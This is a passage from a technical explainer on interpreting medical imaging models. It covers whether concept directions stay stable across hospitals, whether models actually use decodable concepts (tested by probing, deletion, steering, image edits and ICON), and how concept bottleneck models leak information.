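3. Fit a small model that predicts the change from the blacked-out regions, which shows the regions that matter most to each concept.
4. Repeat the analysis after adding a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service.

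They compared the explanations before and after the addition with the Jaccard index. If A is the set of important regions in the original image and B is the set after the addition, the index is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of regions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If regions 1, 2 and 3 matter before the logo and regions 2, 3 and 4 matter after it, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. These are the lowest and highest scores across the four datasets:

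| Concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Qwen2.5-VL, date | Qwen2.5-VL, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

Neither model was stable for all three concepts. MedSAM's explanations for vessels scored only 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo, while its explanations for the optic disc usually stayed the same. Qwen2.5-VL was most stable for lesions and least for the optic disc. Stability also varied by dataset, and MedSAM's score for the optic disc with the logo was at least 0.91 on three datasets but 0.45 on the fourth.

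These numbers are rough because each image has so few regions that a change in one moves the index a lot. Of the 48 scores, 11 are 0.43, or about 3/7. Mollapour and colleagues found that the importance of each concept varied little when they repeated the analysis on an unchanged image. But they did not express this variation as a Jaccard index, so it is unclear how much of the lost overlap the date or logo caused.

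They also varied the contrast of one photograph and simulated a blink, changes that are closer to the differences between cameras and clinics. The small model from the third step usually still predicted the scores for vessels and lesions. For the optic disc, it sometimes did worse than always guessing the average score.

A low index is a warning, but a high one does not show that the name is right, because a stable explanation can still be in the wrong place. On the ODIR dataset, Qwen2.5-VL's explanations for vessels scored 1.00 with both the date and the logo, but they matched the reference regions for vessels little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56.

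A concept's meaning can change even if its heatmap stays in the right place. If a direction responded to effusions at one hospital and to collapse of the lower lung at another, the heatmap could highlight the base of the lung at both.

### Comparing directions between hospitals

Cosine similarity has a related weakness. If a hospital adopts a model along with its concept directions, each direction has a similarity of 1 with the original, even if it responds to something different in the new images. The comparison is informative only if each hospital derives the direction from its own images.

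Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, did this with two public collections of chest X-rays, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one called CheXpert. Their model was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress X-rays and rebuild them, without any disease labels. For each CAV they used 250 X-rays with a given label and 250 without it. They report these average similarities for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung:

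| CAVs compared | Single CAVs | Averages of several CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| NIH with NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| CheXpert with CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| NIH with CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Maksudov and colleagues take the 0.41 as evidence that the concept generalises, since random directions had a similarity of about 0. The table also supports a less favourable reading. A cosine similarity of 0.41 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, and this gap between the collections must be largely systematic, because averaging removes most of the variation that comes from the choice of examples and raises the similarity within each collection to 0.97. The cause could be different patients, machines or labels. The labels may differ because the two collections used different procedures to extract them from radiology reports.

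It is also unclear whether what the two directions share represents atelectasis. Maksudov and colleagues added the averaged CAVs to the activations of X-rays, rebuilt the images and compared the pixels that changed with the marked area of disease. The overlap (Jaccard index) was only 0.03 for the CheXpert direction and 0.04 for the NIH one. For an enlarged heart, which is bigger and always in about the same place, it was 0.22 and 0.36. The atelectasis directions may partly agree because the collections share something else, such as portable X-rays of very ill patients, and a shared shortcut of this kind could even make two hospitals' directions identical.

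### Taking a name to another hospital

*Glyph* tests whether the description of a feature still holds at other hospitals. Its developers trained SAEs on data from Stanford's main hospital and applied them unchanged to data from other patients there, from a community hospital and from four Mayo Clinic hospitals. They trained a separate SAE for each type of data, including abdominal CT images, written reports and laboratory results. For each feature associated with later disease, a language model compared 20 cases that strongly activated the feature with 20 that did not, and wrote a one-sentence description. At each site, the language model then used the description to sort 40 new cases, shown in random order, by whether they strongly activated the feature. Half of them did. A description passed if the language model sorted at least 75% of the cases correctly.

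For features from reports, 88.6% were interpretable at the home hospital, and 76.6% of the interpretations remained valid at the community hospital and 86.7% at the Mayo Clinic. This is encouraging, but reports are the easy case because their text already names the findings. The method could not use the reports to interpret nearly half of the features from CT images, so those features had no reliable name to apply at another hospital. The 75% threshold also makes the percentages somewhat noisy, since a description that is right 80% of the time would fall below it in about one in six tests with 40 cases.

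A feature's name can still fit at another hospital even if the feature no longer predicts the same diagnoses there. The feature for metastatic cancer kept its description at every site. Of its 32 associations with later diagnoses, 26 recurred at the community hospital but none at the Mayo Clinic, probably because hospitals record diagnoses differently. Associations can also recur when a feature's meaning is unknown. Nobody has established what I87, a feature from CT images, shows, but 93 of its 96 associations recurred at the community hospital.

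### Naming the concept again without knowing the old name

*Glyph* tests whether the home hospital's description still separates active from inactive cases. In the example at the start, the name "pleural effusion" could pass this test at hospital B, because patients who need a portable machine are also more likely to have an effusion. The test would not reveal that "portable machine" is the better description.

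A stricter test is to have a team at each hospital name the candidate concept without knowing what the other team called it. None of the studies above did this. It could work as follows:

1. The analyst keeps the model and the direction fixed and gives radiologists at each hospital local images from the whole range of scores, since the strongest examples alone can mislead. Each team writes a description.
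2. Other readers apply both descriptions to the same held-out images from both hospitals, without seeing the scores.
3. The analyst compares the two sets of answers with each other and with the scores.

Some agreement will arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between readers, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose hospital A's team writes "pleural effusion" and hospital B's team writes "portable machine". Among 100 held-out images, each description applies to 40, both apply to 25, and neither applies to 45. The descriptions therefore agree on 70 images. But two unrelated descriptions that each apply to 40% of the images would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%, so κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.38.

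The 30 images on which the descriptions disagree are the most informative. The 15 portable images without an effusion score 2, and the 15 fixed-machine images with an effusion score 1. The direction therefore responds to both properties, but more strongly to the machine. The held-out set must include such images, because the two descriptions would agree on every image if effusions and portable machines always occurred together.

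The teams don't need to use the same words. "Pleural effusion" and "fluid around the lung" count as the same description if readers apply them to the same images. It would also help to have two teams at the same hospital name the concept independently, because their disagreement shows how much variation to expect within one hospital.

### When the response should change

A feature can be active more often at one hospital than another because the patients differ, even if its meaning is the same. In the *Glyph* data, the average age was 54 at Stanford's main hospital and 62 at the Mayo Clinic. Arteries calcify with age, so a feature for calcified arteries should be active more often at the Mayo Clinic.

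The same disease can also look different depending on the patient's position. When a patient stands for an X-ray, fluid around the lung sinks to the base and usually forms a curved upper edge. When the patient lies down, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and appears as a faint haze. A hospital that takes many X-rays of patients in bed will see more of these hazes. A direction for effusions should respond to both appearances, and its heatmap should move with the fluid. If the direction responds only to the curved edge, the name "pleural effusion" was too broad from the beginning, even if the first hospital had no images that could show the problem.

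To tell a real difference from a fault, researchers need to change the equipment while keeping the patient's condition the same. In pathology, a laboratory can do this by scanning one slide on two machines. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends such matched images for improving models after their initial training, and they would be just as useful for testing concepts. Matched X-rays are harder to obtain because a second image exposes the patient to more radiation. Some patients have a portable and a fixed X-ray on the same day for medical reasons, but their posture or the amount of fluid may have changed in between. Radiologists who don't know the scores would therefore have to compare each pair. If they see no change in the effusion but the score has changed, the direction is responding to something else.

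## How is it tested whether the model uses a concept?

Suppose a hospital wants to know why its pneumothorax classifier misses untreated patients. Even if a direction in the classifier's activations reliably represents chest drains, the hospital still needs to know whether the classifier's output depends on that direction. A linear probe can show only that the presence of drains can be decoded from the activations, and the rest of the network may not use that information.

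### Decodable does not mean used

Take the activation h = (2, 1) and the drain direction v = (0.8, 0.6) again. Let the rest of the network compute its output as a weighted sum of the two units, with the weights g = (−0.6, 0.8):

drain score: h·v = 2.2
output: g·h = −0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = −0.4
overlap of output and concept: g·v = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0

To delete the concept, subtract the part of h that lies along v:

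h − (h·v)v = (2, 1) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.24, −0.32)

The drain score is now 0, but the output is still −0.6 × 0.24 + 0.8 × (−0.32) = −0.4. Deleting the concept lowers a linear output by (h·v)(g·v), which is zero here because g·v is zero. If the weights were g = (1, 0) instead, the output would fall from 2 to 0.24. A drain probe would be equally accurate in both cases, because g is not used to fit it.

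Trained networks can carry information they do not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. Networks can also use information that probes barely detect, so a poor probe result does not prove that a model ignores a concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both cases in vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks keep a separate list of numbers for each patch of an image. In the middle layers, the lists for patches with objects influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the lists for the same patches, but these no longer influenced the prediction.

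Different directions can decode the same concept about equally well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used two methods to derive directions for three types of error in medical language models. The directions differed clearly between the methods but classified the errors about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%. Changing the activation along one direction may therefore have a different effect from changing it along the other.

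Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that several common measures of whether a model uses a concept agree when the output is linear. If the activations vary along the concept's direction v, then the gradient along v, the effect of deleting the concept and the effect of replacing its score are all zero exactly when g·v = 0, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. Real networks are not linear, so these measures can disagree and the choice of test matters.

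### Sensitivity along a direction

Kim and colleagues' TCAV method (testing with concept activation vectors) needs only a gradient. If s(h) is the output for a class, the sensitivity of image x to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇s(h)·v

which is the rate at which the output would change if h moved slightly along v. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive S(x).

Since a CAV from random images also produces a score, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They refit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different random set of negative examples, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In the worked example, if one refit gives v = (0.81, 0.59), then g·v is −0.014 for every image and the score is 0. If another gives (0.79, 0.61), then g·v is +0.014 and the score is 1. From a single run, one would conclude that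 the drain consistently lowers or raises the output. Over many runs the scores average about 0.5, and the test correctly detects no effect.

Passing the test shows that the effect has a consistent sign, but the effect may still be negligible. For example, with g = (0.01, 0), the sensitivity is only 0.008 for every image, yet the score is 1 in every run and the result is highly significant. An analyst should therefore also report the size of S(x).

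The derivative also measures only the effect of a very small change. If the output starts to rise only when the drain score passes 3, an image with a score of 2.2 has a sensitivity of zero, even though a more visible drain would change the diagnosis. If a CAV mixes drains with pneumothorax, a large derivative along it could come from either.

### How much of the output do the concepts recover?

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure the completeness of a set of concepts by trying to recover the model's output f(x) from the concept scores c(x) alone:

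completeness error = the lowest possible RMSE between f(x) and η(c(x)), over all functions η

RMSE is the root mean squared error over the images. A stricter version, the fidelity error, allows no free choice of η. It uses the scores to rebuild the activation, passes the result through the rest of the original network, and compares the outputs. The two errors are related by

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

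where the reconstruction error is the RMSE between original and rebuilt activations, and L limits how fast the output can change with the activation. In the worked example, the drain feature alone rebuilds (2, 1) as 2.2v = (1.76, 1.32), which is off by a distance of 0.4. The output becomes 0 instead of −0.4, so the fidelity error is also 0.4. That is the most the bound allows, since L is the length of g, which is 1. The error reaches this limit because the part of the activation lost in rebuilding, (0.24, −0.32), lies along g.

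Adding the second feature from the earlier dictionary, d₂ = (0.6, −0.8), at strength 0.4 makes the reconstruction perfect. The set is then complete, but g·d₂ = −1, so d₂ contributes the entire output and the drain feature none of it.

Another problem is that η can be chosen freely. If drains and pneumothorax always occur together in the test images, a function of the drain score could recover the pneumothorax output of a network that ignores drains. Completeness then measures a correlation between concepts and output, without any intervention.

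*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal et al., 2026) provides evidence that recovering the output is too easy a test. Its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), has a language model propose 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each part of an image. LAD keeps these scores fixed and finds one direction per phrase that, weighted by the scores, together rebuild the classifier's activations.

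Akash and colleagues compared LAD with three methods that find unnamed concepts, using 500 classes of everyday photographs. After reconstruction, all four kept at least 97.6% of the original predictions. They differed far more on deletion, where a high score means that removing the top-ranked concepts quickly damages the prediction. ICE kept 99.7% of predictions but scored only 0.545 on deletion, compared with 0.902 for LAD and 0.939 for FACE, the best method. LAD scored highest on insertion (0.973), which measures how well adding the top concepts restores the prediction. When LAD learned its concept scores freely instead of taking them from CLIP, it kept its accuracy, but its attributions became much less faithful.

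### Deleting a concept

Deleting a concept tests whether the model depends on it. Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for this in language models in 2021, called amnesic probing. It extends the subtraction in the worked example to concepts that occupy several directions. The analyst trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe can find the concept. The analyst then runs the rest of the network on the reduced activations and compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe decodes a property need not correlate with how much the model depends on it.

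*Decodability is Not Causality* also cites later work showing that removal must be complete and selective. Linear removal can easily be incomplete. In an experiment on bird photographs, Fel, Kowal and colleagues erased the background from one layer of an image model while training continued. Linear probes at that layer then performed close to chance, but a non-linear probe still detected the background with an AUC above 0.98, and two layers later linear probes could detect it again. If the model's output had stayed the same, an analyst with only linear probes might have concluded that the model did not depend on the background.

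Selectivity fails when concept directions overlap. Suppose pneumothorax has the direction p = (1, 0), and the output is the component of h along p. For h = (2, 1), deleting the drain direction v = (0.8, 0.6) lowers the output from 2 to 0.24, because v and p point in similar directions. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the model uses the drain, when its output depends only on the pneumothorax direction.

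Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, applied deletion to Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model for mammograms, with a classifier for suspicious calcifications or for masses. Nakka trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Mammo-CLIP's last layer and, for each finding, ranked the features by their average activation, separately for images with the finding and images without it. One intervention kept only the top k features from the two rankings, and the other set only those features to zero. In several of the cases tested, keeping about ten features nearly restored the original AUC. Setting more than ten to zero made the AUC drop sharply.

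The result suggests that a small group of features carries most of the signal, but it does not show that each feature in the group matters. Ranking by average activation also favours features that are active on nearly every image. Setting ten of the strongest features to zero changes the activation a lot, so some damage is likely whatever they represent. Zeroing ten other features of similar strength would show how much damage to expect from a change of that size, but the main text reports no such comparison.

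Nakka also checked where the features respond. For calcifications, seven of the top ten features responded strongly inside the area that experts had marked. Feature 15699 responded to the background and stayed active whether or not calcifications were present. Nakka concludes that background features influence the model's decision. This is plausible, since the deleted group included such features, but testing it would require deleting only those features.

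In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) deleted features one at a time in three models that write chest X-ray reports. For each of about 500 candidate features per layer, they had the model write 100 reports again and counted the errors with GREEN, an automated tool that compares a report with the radiologist's. In one layer of a model called RadVLM, deleting any one of 80 features reduced false findings and increased missed ones. These features probably make the model more likely to mention a finding.

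In another layer, deleting a single feature increased false findings for 494 of the 500 features tested. It would be surprising if almost every feature prevented false findings. Deletion itself may disturb the model, or the original reports may have had unusually few false findings by chance, which would affect all 500 comparisons. Counting only whether false findings rose or fell makes it hard to distinguish these explanations from an effect specific to the deleted feature.

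### Pushing the model along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

If the model uses the concept, it should report it more when α is positive and less when α is negative. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model that drafts reports for X-rays of the whole body. They first tested whether the model encodes a finding and then whether it uses it. For each of 17 chest findings, the direction was the difference between the average activations with and without the finding. These directions separated new cases with a mean AUC of 0.873, ranging from 0.776 for pleural effusion to 0.999 for scoliosis (a curved spine).

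They then steered the model on cases without the finding and recorded the change in the logit of the first part of the finding's name. The logit is the model's raw score for a word or word fragment, before conversion into a probability. A strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the average activation. Six of the findings show the range of results:

| Finding | AUC | Change at −1 | Change at +1 | Change at +2 |
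|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.832 | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Pneumonia | 0.843 | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.797 | −3.65 | −0.60 | −2.64 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.776 | −2.01 | −3.20 | −4.95 |
| Atelectasis | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |

Eight of the 17 directions lowered the logit when subtracted and raised it when added at both positive strengths. Subtracting the other nine also lowered the logit, and Mall and colleagues consider these directions dependable for suppressing a finding. But adding them at strength 2 lowered the logit too, in several cases by more than subtraction did. The simplest explanation is that any change of this size makes the word less likely. Random directions of the same length would test this, but the report describes no such control. The evidence that the model uses the concept is therefore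 good for eight findings and weak for the other nine, including pneumothorax.

The results also show that decodability is a poor indicator of use. The directions that worked both ways had a higher average AUC than the rest among the chest findings (0.93 against 0.82), but a lower one among 24 findings in bones and joints (0.87 against 0.92). A loose fragment of bone or cartilage in a joint was almost perfectly decodable, with an AUC of 0.999, but adding its direction lowered the logit by more than 3.

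Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used stronger controls, in language models that read hospital discharge notes. The models had to assign each note to one of 17 groups of diseases, and steering along the correct group's direction was supposed to make the correct answer more likely. The four controls were:

- directions derived after shuffling the disease labels, to check that the procedure doesn't produce effective directions from arbitrary groups of notes;
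- the direction for a different disease group, to check that any medical direction would not do as well;
- random directions of the same length, to measure the effect of disturbing the model;
- the direction that most directly raises the probability of the answer letter, to rule out an effect that bypasses the medical concept.

In one of the eleven models, steering raised the probability of the correct answer by 6.9 percentage points, or 4.4 after subtracting the effect of random directions. The effect was much smaller in several other models, and in two nothing remained after the subtraction. The effect also varied by layer within the first model: it was 0.283 in the most effective layers and 0.022 in others from which the disease group could be decoded about equally well.

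Steering often changes more than the concept. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) steered SAE features in MAIRA-2, another model that writes chest X-ray reports. A language model compared 7,906 reports before and after steering and scored changes related to the feature's name separately from all other changes. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change. Steering a feature named "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" added a collapsed lung and a second effusion to one report.

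Some of these failures may be due to the measurement. A report that already mentions effusions on both sides should not change when the analyst steers towards effusion. In another report, steering towards effusion also added atelectasis, which often accompanies an effusion. But effects unrelated to a feature's name suggest that the name is wrong, the feature mixes several concepts, or the steering was too strong.

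A common objection to steering and deletion is that they can create activations that no real image would produce. Suppose again that the output responds to the drain score only above 3, and that no real X-ray scores more than 2.5. Steering would change the output, although the model never uses the direction on real images. Analysts can reduce this risk by taking smaller steps or by replacing the score with that of another real image, h̃:

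h′ = h − (h·v)v + (h̃·v)v

This keeps the score within its normal range, but it can still produce an unrealistic combination, such as a high drain score in an otherwise healthy chest.

### Editing the image

An edit to the image itself tests the whole network, from the pixels to the diagnosis. The analyst creates two versions of an X-ray that differ only in the drain and compares the outputs:

effect of the drain = f(x with drain) − f(x without drain)

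The average change in the model's output over many patients measures how much the model relies on drains, and calculating it requires no concept direction. This makes it the strongest of these tests, provided that the edit changes nothing except the drain. An image generator that erases a drain might also alter the edge of the lung beneath it or leave a faint trace that affects the model's output. Radiologists can check the edited images only for changes they can see.

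Fel, Kowal and colleagues used edited pairs in their bird experiment, where clean edits are easy. They trained an image model on 2,066 pictures in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, then tested it on new birds pasted onto both backgrounds. In the worst combination of bird and background, the model was right only 51.6% of the time, so it relied heavily on the background. They then retrained it with penalties for relying on the background, and accuracy in the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%. Under some of the penalties, the background could still be decoded almost perfectly, so the retrained model still had this information but used it much less.

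A change in output after the drain is removed from an image doesn't show that a particular direction in the activation carries the effect. To test the direction, the analyst can remove the drain and then restore the original drain score by moving the activation along that direction. Suppose the output equals the first unit's activation, the drain direction is v = (0.8, 0.6), and the edit changes the activation from (2, 1) to (0.4, 0.2). The output falls by 1.6 and the drain score falls from 2.2 to 0.44. Adding 1.76v restores the score and raises the output from 0.4 to 1.808. The direction therefore accounts for 1.408 of the 1.6, or 88% of the drain's effect.

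### When correlated concepts share the credit

Many concepts cannot be changed in an input without changing others. For example, nobody can edit a brain scan so that only the patient's income changes. Analysts then have to use data in which age, sex, income and disease are correlated, and if they test each concept separately, they may attribute an effect to all four when it comes from only one.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, analyse all the concepts together, along with the outcome that the model predicts. For each layer, they divide the variance of the activations into shares that add up to 1:

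share of concept 1 + … + share of concept q + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

The method finds a weighted combination of concepts that varies as closely as possible with a weighted combination of units, subtracts it, and repeats. Within each combination, it takes the concepts from largest weight to smallest and credits each one only with the variance it adds to those before it. Suppose drains alone explain 30% of the variance, pneumothorax alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 31%. If drains have the larger weight, they get 30% and pneumothorax gets 1%. This rule reduces false alarms, but it may give too little credit to a concept the model uses if a correlated concept has a larger weight.

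Rane and colleagues checked ICON against a known answer using skin photographs. They added an artificial microscope-lens effect to some of the melanoma images and trained ten networks, each with the effect in a different proportion of those images. ICON's share for the lens in the final output, relative to the other concepts and outcomes, rose from about 0% to 43% as the networks learned to rely on it. They then tested a network trained without the lens on image sets in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON's share stayed below 1%, while the score from a linear probe rose to as much as 12% because the probe measured the correlation in the test images.

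A network distinguished binge drinkers from others by their brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on a subset in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports ICON's result, although the smaller training set may account for some of it.

In another network, which estimated age from brain scans, a probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age. ICON attributed practically none of the variance in the output to employment status, and a separate statistical test found no significant link between it and the prediction after accounting for age and the other concepts. About 22% of the variance remained unexplained, which may be due to unlisted concepts or a non-linear effect of the listed ones.

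ICON is observational, so Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with targeted tests. It is mainly used to narrow a long list of correlated concepts to a few worth testing with an intervention.

### Backup pathways and unstated assumptions

A model can use a concept even if deleting a unit that responds to it has no effect. Suppose two units both respond to a drain in an image, and the output is the larger of their activations. If both activations are 1, deleting either unit leaves the output at 1, and only deleting both reduces it to 0. An analyst who tests one unit at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Deleting groups of units can reveal this redundancy, and so can editing the drain out of the image, because that removes the information before it reaches either unit.

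An intervention can also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Lin and Liu (2026) call the assumption that this does not happen "pathway exclusivity" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a seemingly correct direction had the expected effect on a model's behaviour, but so did changing a direction at right angles to it. This effect was therefore not enough to identify the direction that the model uses.

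Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers on the inner workings of neural networks state such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five papers supported a causal claim with a measure, such as the effect of deleting a component, without explaining why it would identify the cause, and three more explained this only in part. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one and explain what would follow if the assumptions did not hold.

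Only one person assessed the ten deliberately chosen papers, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. In a second audit, two people assessed 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed assumptions discussed in the main text. They agreed on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. Undisclosed assumptions don't make a conclusion false, but they make it harder for readers to judge, for example, whether Mall and colleagues' subtraction results reflect the findings themselves or the size of the push.

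### A concept the model uses may be a shortcut

Tests of functional use can show that a model uses a concept, but not whether it should. A direction for chest drains and a direction for the edge of a collapsed lung could pass the same tests with the same results. Deciding which of the two is sound evidence takes medical knowledge.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues tried to automate that judgment for pneumothorax. They trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. The classifier consisted of a fixed image encoder, RAD-DINO, and a linear output. When they tested it on all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, its accuracy on the worst combination was 33.3%. The same classifier reached 56.0% when trained on balanced data.

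They then trained an SAE on the encoder and selected the 120 features that best separated the two classes. An agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 described each feature and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue. It gave 38 features a score of at least 8, including features for chest drains, the wires of heart monitors, text printed on the image and the image border. A second agent, which looked only for tubes and lines, chose 24. These ratings are based on what each feature shows, so they do not establish that the classifier uses it.

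The next step tested use indirectly. The researchers combined the chosen features into a small set of directions and retrained the classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to them. For a single direction, one version of the training objective was

loss = classification error + λ × average of (∇s(h)·v)²

For a linear output, ∇s(h) is g, so the penalty pushes g·v towards zero, as in the worked example. The encoder stays fixed, so the drain remains as decodable as before. With the agents' directions, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training. This is evidence that the original classifier relied on something within those directions, but not that it relied on each of the 38 features.

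The method still relied partly on drain labels, because the agents' directions came from X-rays balanced by drain status and the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on labelled groups. Each group in the test set contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is also close to guessing, and the classifier still could not reliably recognise an untreated pneumothorax even though it relied less on the drain.

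## Does building concepts into the model meet the requirements?

Training against the drain direction was an attempt to change what an existing pneumothorax classifier relied on. With a concept bottleneck model, the developer chooses this before training, by listing the concepts and designing the model to compute the diagnosis from their scores alone. This design seems to meet all three requirements. The scores are interpretable to clinicians because people named the concepts, stable because every training run ties them to the same labels, and used by the model because the diagnosis has no other input.

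Clinicians can also correct the model. Suppose a bottleneck model computes

logit of pneumothorax = 4 × absent lung markings + 1 × pleural disease − 2

and gives an X-ray the scores 0.2 and 0.5. The logit is −0.7, a probability of 33%. A radiologist who sees that the lung markings are missing changes 0.2 to 1, and the probability rises to 92%. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections substantially improved accuracy, and that bottleneck models could also be more robust when the images changed.

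### What a correction can show

Dong, Lin and Yang (2025), in *CoPA*, tested corrections on photographs of skin lesions. Their model scores seven features from a clinical checklist and uses them to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. They changed one or two concepts per image, either correcting wrong predictions or corrupting right ones:

| Change | Accuracy | Difference in percentage points |
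|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | – |
| One wrong concept corrected | 86.5% | +0.5 |
| Two wrong concepts corrected | 87.1% | +1.1 |
| One right concept corrupted | 83.6% | −2.4 |
| Two right concepts corrupted | 82.8% | −3.2 |

All four changes went in the expected direction, so the diagnosis does depend on the concepts. Corrections had less room to affect accuracy, because they could help only with the 14% of images that the model misdiagnosed. Even so, the gains are small. The test set had about 124 images, so 1.1 points is one or two images, and accuracy without any changes varied by 0.5 points between training runs. The model got 77.1% of the concepts right, so the average image had about 1.6 wrong concepts. Correcting two concepts should therefore have removed most of the concept errors, but most of the wrong diagnoses remained. Either the seven features don't determine the diagnosis,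 or the model combines them badly.

We also learn little about medicine from a successful correction. Koh and colleagues stress that they change a concept's value inside the model, not in reality, and that a correction can improve accuracy even if the concept does not cause the outcome. If the list included "chest drain", correcting its score would probably improve the accuracy of a pneumothorax model.

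### Leakage

A chest X-ray model might use the concept "opacity", a pale area in the lung, with data from two hospitals. Some opacities are so faint that radiologists mark them as present only 60% of the time, so the most accurate score for these images is 0.60. Among patients with such images, 73% have pneumonia at hospital A and 27% at hospital B. If the model gives every faint opacity a score of 0.60, the score doesn't distinguish the hospitals, and the model's best estimate of the chance of pneumonia is 50%.

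Now let the score be 0.62 at hospital A and 0.58 at hospital B, and let the diagnosis layer compute

logit of pneumonia = 50 × (opacity score − 0.60)

The logit is +1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B, which gives exactly the right probabilities of 73% and 27%. With equal numbers of images from both hospitals, the average losses (cross-entropy, where lower is better) are:

| Opacity score at A and B | Concept loss | Diagnosis loss |
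|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.6730 | 0.693 |
| 0.62 and 0.58 | 0.6738 | 0.582 |

Encoding the hospital in the score raises the concept loss by 0.0008 and lowers the diagnosis loss by 0.111, so joint training will favour it unless the concept loss has a very large weight. A radiologist would read scores of 0.62 and 0.58 as "probably an opacity", and any test of concept accuracy would count both the same way.

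Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. When a user marks a concept as present, its score is commonly replaced with the 95th percentile of the scores in the data. Suppose this percentile is 0.95. A radiologist at hospital B who confirms a faint opacity then raises the probability of pneumonia from 27% to almost 100%, although the original score of 0.58 already meant that the opacity was more likely present than not. The probability rises this much because the diagnosis layer had learned to react to differences of a few hundredths, and the correction changed the score by 0.37.

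Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the training objective. It requires each score to contain the information about its concept, but doesn't forbid it from containing anything else. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image. The missing condition is

I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0

which means that, once we know whether concept j is present, its score Z_j tells us nothing more about the image X. The incentive to leak arises when the listed concepts do not fully determine the diagnosis, as is usual in practice.

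Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

γ × Σⱼ (z_j − t_j)²

Here z_j is the raw score before conversion to a probability, and the target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each raw score. The scores 0.62 and 0.58 correspond to raw scores of 0.49 and 0.32, and noise of that size would mostly hide the difference.

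A simpler remedy is to use hard concepts, rounding each score to 0 or 1 before computing the diagnosis. Both hospitals' scores then become 1 and no longer reveal the hospital. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report that hard concepts leak more than soft ones, whereas Almudévar and colleagues describe rounding as an improvised bottleneck. The example supports Almudévar and colleagues, but rounding doesn't always prevent leakage. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 would become 1 and 0 and still reveal the hospital. The model would then label the same faint opacity as present at one hospital and absent at the other, and checking the concepts could catch that error.

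### Several meanings can fit the same labels

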